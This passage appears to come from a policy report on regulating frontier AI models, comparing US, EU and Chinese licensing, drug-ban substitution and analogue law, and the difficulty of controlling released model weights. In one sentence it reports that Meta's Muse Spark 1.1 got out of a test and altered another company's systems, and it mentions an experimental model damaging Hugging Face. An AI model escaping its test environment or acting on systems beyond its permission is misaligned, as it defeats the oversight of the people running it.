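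The Center for American Progress leans Democratic, but the argument also has supporters on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) published the view of Dean Ball, who had said from the start that the June order would become compulsory preapproval. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

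The official may be right in law, since no statute requires a developer to wait. But these arrangements lack some features of a real licence. An applicant for a reactor licence can read the requirements, knows who will decide and can challenge a refusal in court. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

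The secrecy makes the usual problems of licensing worse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials letting the Republican Party try a new model before an election while the Democrats wait. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to blacklist the company, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Officials could have sent the same letter whether they had a sound reason or were using a pretext to retaliate.

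Even people who want a licensing power dislike this version. Anthropic's chief executive had called that same month for a government power to block models that independent tests find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. On Stigler's account, an incumbent's request for licences is normally suspect, although this incumbent was the first company to suffer. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate a model and no remedies in proportion to what it finds.

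On 29 September the White House and AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the standards are settled. The accord sets deadlines for the companies' promises but adds no legal duty to get permission.

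### Europe and China

The European Union has taken almost the opposite route, with published rules and no approval before release. The developer of a general-purpose model that the AI Act presumes to pose a systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess the risks, try to break its own safeguards and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and requiring developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Alphabet's current rate of revenue, 3% is about $15 billion, compared with California's $1 million.

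A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, and it knows in advance what the Commission may ask for. But the EU process is slower. If a tester found a dangerous jailbreak, the American government could have the model taken offline the same day, while the Commission would normally start by asking the company questions.

China requires public AI services to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, and they take this as proof that prior review need not stop a fast-moving industry. The number supports their point about speed, but the assessment also checks whether answers are politically acceptable, so a permit system can screen for whatever the state chooses to test.

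| Measure | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Voluntary inspection | Close to a permit for the leading developers |
| US directive of 12 June | Licence needed for foreign users | Total ban on outside use until 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Voluntary limit | Closed list of users until the July go-ahead |
| September accord | Voluntary inspection by private auditors | Too early to say |
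| EU powers since August | Registration with inspection | Too early to say |
| Chinese filing rules | Permit for public services | Permit |

### What an AI licence would have to test

None of these measures requires permission to train a model. A utility needs a licence before it builds a reactor, but the American review comes at most a month before release, when the weights already exist. OpenAI did not plan to release the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. A training licence could cover such a model, but the regulator would have to judge it before anyone could test it.

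While the developer holds the weights, a licence can cover the model, and the developer can decide who may use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos by choosing its partners, and a government that approves the list takes over that decision. A hosted service can cut off a bad user in seconds, which makes access easier to control than it would be for guns. But users can be harder to screen, as Anthropic found when it could not separate foreigners from Americans.

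The test of the model itself is the weaker part. In the example of the thousand applicants, a licence was no longer better than a ban once the harm was large and the office missed three in ten dangerous applicants. METR doubts that current methods would reliably detect a badly misaligned model, and a single approval could put such a model in front of millions of users. The case for licensing for catastrophic risks therefore depends on better tests, or on a licence that lets officials keep inspecting and withdraw permission quickly.

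Withdrawing a licence works only for hosted models, because nobody can recall copies of published weights. A regulator can license the publication of weights, but must decide before they are released. American free-speech law may limit such licensing, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such scheme should include speech protections even if weights turn out not to be speech.

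## Substitution and the controlled-substance analogue problem

Banning a dangerous thing prevents harm only if people do not replace it with something as bad. Substitution occurs when users or makers switch from a controlled thing to an uncontrolled one that serves the same purpose. In Bystranowski and Mungan's formula, substitution keeps H(s), the harm offenders do under the ban, close to H(0), the harm they do without it.

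Suppose a ban stops someone from using a thing that does harm h on average. There is a chance r that this person turns to a substitute, which does harm k. The ban reduces harm only if

r × k < h

A ban therefore still reduces harm when people can substitute if the next-best means is less harmful, which makes k small, or if it is so expensive or hard to get that few people switch, which makes r small. If half the users switch, the ban increases total harm once the substitute is more than twice as harmful as the original.

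Some bans work even though nearly everybody switches to a substitute. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, the gases in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced them with gases that damage the ozone layer far less or not at all. But some of the replacements trap a lot of heat, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

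When something is banned, users may buy a substitute, and makers may change their ingredients or design. Production can also move to a place the ban doesn't reach. This seems to have happened after the United States limited access to cold medicine, since methamphetamine from Mexico probably replaced what small American laboratories had made.

### OxyContin and heroin

It is usually hard to tell whether users or makers have adapted, because both do so at once. A 2010 change to the painkiller OxyContin made the users' response unusually easy to isolate. OxyContin releases an opioid, oxycodone, over twelve hours, but people who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. No law banned the old pill, but it disappeared from pharmacies across the country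 within months. Purdue was the only legal manufacturer, so no other could fill the gap, and what remained to observe was mainly how users responded.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. The researchers took deaths from death certificates for 1999 to 2013 and fitted the equation

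Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Mₛ + error

Here Yₛₜ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t, and Mₛ is the state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. The term αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, and γₜ for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The coefficient δₜ is the number of extra deaths per 100,000 people associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse.

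In each year until 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse had almost no relationship to its heroin deaths. The relationship strengthened sharply in 2011 and kept growing. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a 0.8-point fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point that misuse fell, or roughly one extra death a year for every 320 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

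The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the reformulated OxyContin pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it depends on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse.

Other explanations fit less well. At about the same time, Florida closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, but leaving Florida out barely changed the result. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and heroin prices did not fall further in the states that had misused more OxyContin.

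Deaths from drugs like oxycodone probably fell, but heroin deaths rose enough to offset the decline. Total overdose deaths did not fall detectably, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. This could happen even if r, in the condition above, was not large. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. That makes r about 0.23, so the switch to heroin alone would cancel the gain if heroin was more than about 4.3 times as deadly to these users as OxyContin.

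Alpert and colleagues thought the new pill might eventually do good by preventing new addictions. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the data to 2017 and found the opposite. That year, a state with an earlier misuse rate one standard deviation (0.23 points) higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people, counting all drugs. The national rate was about 22. Nearly all of the additional deaths involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, which dealers had begun mixing into heroin. First-time admissions for heroin treatment also rose, so there was no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent.

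The later result is somewhat weaker evidence because fentanyl spread first in the eastern states, where dealers sell heroin as a white powder that is easy to mix with it, and that geography could explain part of the pattern. The first study also covers only people with an addiction, who have more reason than most to look for a replacement. A casual user of a banned thing may give it up, but a determined attacker may look for a replacement, as people with an addiction do.

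### New variants of listed drugs

A government can respond to substitution by banning the substitutes too. This is difficult with drugs, because a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule to get a new substance with much the same effect. An analogue is a new variant that does what a banned thing does but is not covered by the wording of the ban.

A variant of a banned drug can be more harmful than the original. In 1982 several young Californians developed symptoms like those of advanced Parkinson's disease after injecting what dealers sold as synthetic heroin. The drug was an unlisted relative of a legal painkiller, contaminated with a toxic by-product. Listing each new drug as it appears is also slow. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, and by July it had to ban naphyrone, which sellers had offered as a replacement. In 2014 the European Union's drugs agency recorded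 101 substances it had not seen before, about two a week.

The US Congress tried to get ahead of the chemists with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), published by FindLaw, the Act's definition of an analogue has three parts:

- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists;
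- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug;
- a particular person claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Courts treat a substance that meets the definition of an analogue as if it were on the strictest list of controlled substances, provided that someone intends it for human consumption. The definition has three parts: a structure similar to a controlled drug's, a similar effect, or a claimed or intended similar effect. Because "or" joins the last two parts, it was unclear how many a prosecutor had to prove. If a similar effect were enough, strong coffee might qualify. In *McFadden* the government accepted that it had to prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended.

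### What the prosecutor has to prove

The main objection to the Act is that it is vague. The American constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair warning of what it forbids and to limit the discretion of police and juries. Chemists have no agreed scale of similarity. A drug may act quite differently from a listed one despite differing by a single atom, or act the same despite having a quite different structure. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado refused to apply the Act to one drug because experts could not agree whether its structure was similar enough. Since each jury decides for itself, juries could also disagree about whether the same substance is an analogue.

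Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", using words from the Act. He argued that he had not known the law covered them. The judge told the jury it only had to find that he knowingly sold a substance with such effects and meant people to consume it. The jury convicted him.

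The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. The prosecutor can show that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was. Alternatively, the prosecutor can show that he knew the specific analogue he was dealing with, including the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the mistaken instruction had affected the verdict.

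McFadden had also argued that the Act would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew those features. The Court replied that the statute was clear, and that a knowledge requirement makes vagueness less of a problem anyway. This is a fair answer to the complaint about warning, since a seller who knows the law covers his powder cannot claim surprise, but a weaker one to the complaint about discretion, because a jury must still decide whether two molecules are substantially similar.

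Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both used as cough suppressants and as recreational drugs, and asked which one the law controls. Few people could say that it is hydrocodone.

### Banning by effect and by chemical family

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect instead of their chemical structure. It forbids making, supplying or importing any substance that affects a person's mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if people are likely to consume it for that effect. Since that would include beer and coffee, the Act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines. Simple possession is not an offence except in prison.

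A definition by effect leaves chemists little to design around, but people can still argue about which effects count. In 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that poppers, an inhaled drug popular in nightclubs, fell outside the Act because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in a case about another drug, the Court of Appeal decided that indirect effects count, which put the legal status of poppers in doubt again.

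Shops largely stopped selling the new drugs. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4% in the Act's first year. The Home Office's 2018 review also found that street dealers had taken over some of the trade, and that use continued among homeless people. The Act seems to have worked best on people who bought from shops for convenience.

In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration took a different approach to fentanyl by temporarily banning all "fentanyl-related substances", defined as any molecule made by changing fentanyl in one or more of five listed ways. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular substance has any effect, so the rule is much less vague than the 1986 Act. But it also covers some substances that government tests found to have little or no opioid effect.

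Police encounters with new fentanyl variants fell by nearly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19, according to Congress's auditors. China's 2019 ban on the whole family may explain some of the drop, since many of the variants came from there. But the variants had never been the main problem. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal outside medicine. Much of it came from Mexican laboratories that used imported ingredients.

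Around 2019 another family of opioids, the nitazenes, began to appear in Europe and North America. Swiss chemists had developed them in the 1950s, but no country had approved them as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl, and they have a different chemical skeleton, so the fentanyl rule does not cover them. Britain's National Crime Agency linked them to 333 deaths in 2024. Britain banned nitazenes as a family in January 2025 and China followed that summer. The timing suggests that makers switched to nitazenes because fentanyls were banned, but there may be other reasons, such as the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium growing, which threatened Europe's heroin supply.

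### Three ways to draft a ban on AI models

Legislators could define a banned AI model in the same ways that they define a banned drug.

| What the ban refers to | Drug law | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named items | Lists of controlled drugs | The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models | New versions and rival models fall outside it |
| A measurable property | The fentanyl family rule | Thresholds for training compute | It includes harmless models and misses dangerous ones built another way |
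| An effect | Britain's 2016 Act | A ban on models with a dangerous capability | Tests and experts disagree about what qualifies |

Banning models by name gives the clearest warning but is the easiest rule to evade, because a developer could train the same model a little further and release it under a new name. The law could also cover derivatives, as the smallpox offence does for those with more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. That might work for a lightly retrained model, because nearly all its weights stay close to their original values. A distilled model would still escape the ban, since it need not share any weights with the original.

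A training-compute threshold resembles the fentanyl rule because a regulator can apply it without deciding what the model can do. It has similar weaknesses. A company could cross the threshold with an enormous model that only forecasts the weather, while other developers can stay below it as training becomes more efficient. Improvements made after the main training run are also hard to capture. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. A rule that counted only the main run would give both models the same compute figure.

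A ban on dangerous capabilities addresses the actual worry most directly, but it is the hardest to apply. Even ordinary abilities are hard to compare. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on one test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a harder test it scored 13 against 26, according to Zhao Ying (2026) in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts it behind both Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on a ranking of business documents. If a law covered any model "substantially similar" to Opus 4.8, one expert witness could cite the first test to argue that GLM-5.2 was covered, and another could cite the second to argue that it was not.

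Capability can also change after release. A drug's effect stays the same after it is sold, but users may give a model better tools, more time or better instructions and find that it can do things its developer never saw. A model could therefore come under the ban even if nobody changed its weights. A law could set the tests in advance, but developers could then train for them.

The knowledge requirement in *McFadden* would be awkward to apply here. The developer would have to know either that the law covered the model or about the features that brought it under the law, and a developer that never ran the tests might know neither. American courts usually treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits this defence, but a small firm could plausibly say that it couldn't afford the tests.

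Regulators can use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what happens next. This approach still misses dangerous models made with little compute, but most developers would not have to argue about what their models can do.

### After the June directive

The directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, was the first large test of substitution between AI models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a system free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the market's response as immediate and write that "none of this was coincidence".

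The dates are partly right. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on Saturday 13 June but published the weights only on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, among others). The model has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and a model of that size can't be trained overnight, so the directive can at most have affected the launch date and the advertising.

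Even that is a guess. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch odd and speculates that Z.ai wanted to exploit a different complaint about Anthropic, over hidden restrictions on AI researchers. Sakana's slogan does show that a company used the directive to sell its product. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence that Rio's project began in response to the directive.

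The best evidence of what users did comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which tracked the public code changes proposed on GitHub by 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of their changes listed it as the model that had helped. During the suspension, 74.6% listed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best available model. After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% listed Fable 5.

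These programmers lost very little. Hua compared them with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. But acceptance is a blunt measure, because projects accepted more than nine in ten changes anyway, and the programmers themselves had approved 95% of the accepted changes in a sample.

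Hua could identify the model behind a change only from the label that Anthropic's coding tool adds, so the study can't measure how many people moved to another company's model. Most commentators relied instead on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a July story by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. It also quoted the co-founder of a music start-up, who called the shutdown "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative.

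*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post from early July, gives each company's weekly share of OpenRouter usage, measured by the amount of text users sent to its models.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together | GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 32.3% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 29.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 29.4% | 6.7% |

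On these figures the three American companies had already dropped to 33% before the directive, so the directive can't explain the fall AFP reported. Their share then slipped by about three more points. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but it measures Anthropic's loss from the week Fable 5 launched. Anthropic handled about a fifth more text at the end of June than in the first week, because OpenRouter as a whole was growing. The post also overstates GLM's rise by starting it from nothing, when its own daily figures show an older GLM model with nearly 2% of the traffic in early June.

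Price is another explanation for GLM's growth. Willison found most providers charging $4.40 for a million tokens of GLM-5.2's output (a token is a short piece of text), against $25 for Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) gave Fable 5's price as $50. A cheap model that was almost as good would have gained users even without the shutdown, and the OpenRouter data can't separate the two effects. Shares of tokens also differ from shares of spending. By August, Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026).

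Because the directive was meant to stop misuse, what users moved to matters more than how many moved. A would-be hacker who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 got a weaker model that Anthropic could still monitor, which means a small k in the formula. One who switched to GLM-5.2 could run it without monitoring. Interconnects noted in June that its hacking ability was unknown. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the security company Semgrep found it better than Anthropic's coding tool at spotting software flaws, but spotting a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack.

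Interconnects puts the gap between the best closed models and GLM-5.2 at about 6.8 months, counting from the release of an earlier Anthropic model that it judged comparable. If that holds, switching off one company's model withholds an ability for only months, unless other developers also hold theirs back. Some of those developers are American. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that in October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta called the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

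## Copying of model weights and control after release

Since 1986, American law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns. They may still own older ones, which the federal government registers by serial number. The supply can't grow, so these guns often sell for more than $10,000. The system relies on certain facts about guns. A gun is in only one place at a time, so officials can record who has it. Making another one takes materials, tools and skill. And once the police seize a gun, its owner no longer has it.

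None of this is true of a file. The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). They take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and they fit on a portable drive. Making a copy uses only disk space and leaves the original in place. If the police take the drive, the owner may have another copy or can download the file again.

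Enforcement is always imperfect, and this weakens a ban on a file more than a ban on a gun because any remaining file can be copied. Suppose 100,000 people own a banned gun and the police find 99.9% of the guns. The remaining 100 can arm at most 100 people at a time. If the police find the same share of 100,000 copies of a banned file, the remaining 100 can be copied back to 100,000 within days.

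### Encryption software in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the US State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required an arms-export licence. Such software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Americans could use it freely at home. The main purpose of the export control was to keep foreign messages readable by American spies.

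In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote PGP, a program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book, which could be exported without a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program. The State Department had already treated print and disk differently in 1994, when it let a textbook by Bruce Schneier leave the country but refused an export licence for a floppy disk containing code printed in the book.

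Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish a short encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials said he did, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it made people get permission before speaking. An appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court withdrew the decision a few months later so that a larger panel could hear the case. In January 2000, before that hearing, the government let anyone publish encryption source code online as long as they told officials where it was. The larger panel never ruled, so the case is weaker authority for treating code as speech than its fame suggests.

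The controls did affect companies such as Netscape, which offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying the possible keys on about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Weak keys stayed in use long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

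So the rules constrained a company with products to sell but hardly affected volunteers with a scanner. Blocking the release of a frontier model's weights withholds more than blocking the release of an encryption program, because few organisations can train such a model, whereas a good cryptographer anywhere could write a strong program.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The group sued in 2015. Three years later the government agreed to let it publish the files, but a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due.

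The Commerce Department then took over most of these controls. Its export rules normally don't cover published information, but in 2020 it made an exception for guns. Anyone who wants to post a file online needs a licence first if a printer or machine tool can use the file directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that the law treats as the gun. American export law can therefore control a file because somebody intends to publish it, and the usual exemption for published material is a policy choice. New South Wales, in Australia, goes further. Since 2015 it has been a crime there to possess a digital blueprint for a printed gun, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

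These rules have not stopped the designs from spreading. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a gun that uses no parts regulated by European law, and rebels in Myanmar have since fought with it. But someone with a leaked gun file still needs a printer, ammunition and time to have a usable weapon, which the police can then find. Someone with a leaked model needs only a computer, and running the model produces nothing that an officer could recognise.

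### Export and security rules on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal it. Each release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore have narrowed the control. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

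A 2026 Illinois law requires developers to secure their weights against theft. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect weights they have not released. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for strong security, but it exempts a model if people can already download a more capable one.

All of these duties fall on a developer whom officials can identify and inspect, so they are much easier to enforce than a ban on possessing the file. They do not help control a copy that has already been stolen.

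On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American directive of June did almost the reverse, cutting foreigners off from two hosted models.

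The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The exemption would cover Kimi K3, but its developer might need a licence to publish a successor.

### Kimi K3 and the debate over a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that K3 ranked third on one independent index of model ability, second on another and first on a test of web-page coding. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

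For eleven days, a single company held the weights, and governments knew which company it was and what it planned. American officials made threats during that time. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply, were "on the table".

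Moonshot went ahead and released all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, along with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter that day.

Moonshot had some reason to doubt the threats. A US interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

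The list would also have been an odd tool for the purpose. SiliconANGLE describes a listing as effectively banning American companies from using a Chinese laboratory's models without a licence. That seems too strong, because the list restricts what Americans send to a firm, and downloading a model means receiving a file from it. A listing could punish Moonshot for publishing but would not affect the copies.

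China's government was the one that could have stopped the release. It didn't because, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, it has supported open weights partly as a hedge against American limits on computing power. The article also quotes Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, as surprised that China still allowed a model this capable to be released with open weights.

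After the release, debate in the United States turned to the copies. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions. Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban at the end of August.

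In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), opponents of a ban concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in, which supports their argument.

Some of the pressure for a ban is commercial. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for one every three to five months. SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei says Anthropic has never done so, and that he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

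The official complaint against K3 was that Moonshot had copied American models. A ban for that reason would cover a harmless model made by distillation but not a dangerous one made without copying. Ball also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. A ban based on danger would have to apply to American models too, but American policy has moved away from restricting them.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that August's secret testing framework excludes American open-weight models, though officials may add one later if its abilities increase sharply. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) objects to this exclusion. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test and altered another company's systems, yet Meta could avoid review of the next version by publishing its weights.

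### Hosting companies, businesses and large computers

Some control is still possible after publication. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work then, but only at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. MacCarthy's answer is that most people get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or use them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American law can bind all of these companies.

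How much this achieves depends on who is running the model.

| Who runs the model | Whom or what the state can act on | Would a US ban reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up using an American inference provider | The provider | Yes |
| Bank with a copy on its own servers | The bank, its auditors and its regulators | Mostly |
| Group renting chips from an American cloud company | The cloud company, if it knows what is running | Partly |
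| Customer of a provider abroad | The provider's own government | Rarely |
| Criminal gang with its own server | The seller of the hardware | Rarely |
| Person with a smaller model on a laptop | Nobody, until the police search the laptop | Almost never |
| Foreign government | Nobody | No |

Rules are easiest to enforce against large hosts, and Moonshot relies on this itself. If a business sells access to models and, with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million over twelve months, K3's licence requires it to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. From Beijing, Moonshot can expect large American hosts to respect that clause, because they have lawyers and assets, but much less from a small host that keeps quiet.

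Businesses that run their own copies are harder to find, but they have staff who might report them and customers who ask questions. Congress has so far acted only where the government is the customer. Sharma notes that the latest annual defence act ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and that the other enacted limits also work through public purchasing. She thinks an outright ban on downloading might not be lawful.

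A wider ban would also be awkward to draft. A writer for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what would happen to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, or to a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and somebody later hosts in Europe. The writer wants the law to regulate "conduct, not code".

Removing equipment can be expensive even when its location is known. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and Sharma reports that the work is still unfinished after six years. That equipment could be listed because its owners applied for the money, but nobody can compile a similar list of downloaded model weights.

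Governments can also control access to large hardware. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it says closes a route through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that uses controlled chips needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

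The rule shows that the US government can impose conditions on computers outside its territory, as long as they contain American technology. But those conditions depend on who the customer is and how much computing they use. To enforce a ban on a particular model, data-centre operators would have to know which model each customer was running. A customer renting enough chips to run K3, which Balston estimated would cost £31,000 or more a month, looks like any other mid-sized client.

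Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the best models from about a year earlier. An ability that needs a rented server today may be available on a gaming computer by the time a court has dealt with the first case.

### Which users a ban on hosting would stop

The users the law can reach most easily are also the least likely to do harm. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate American companies, but bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

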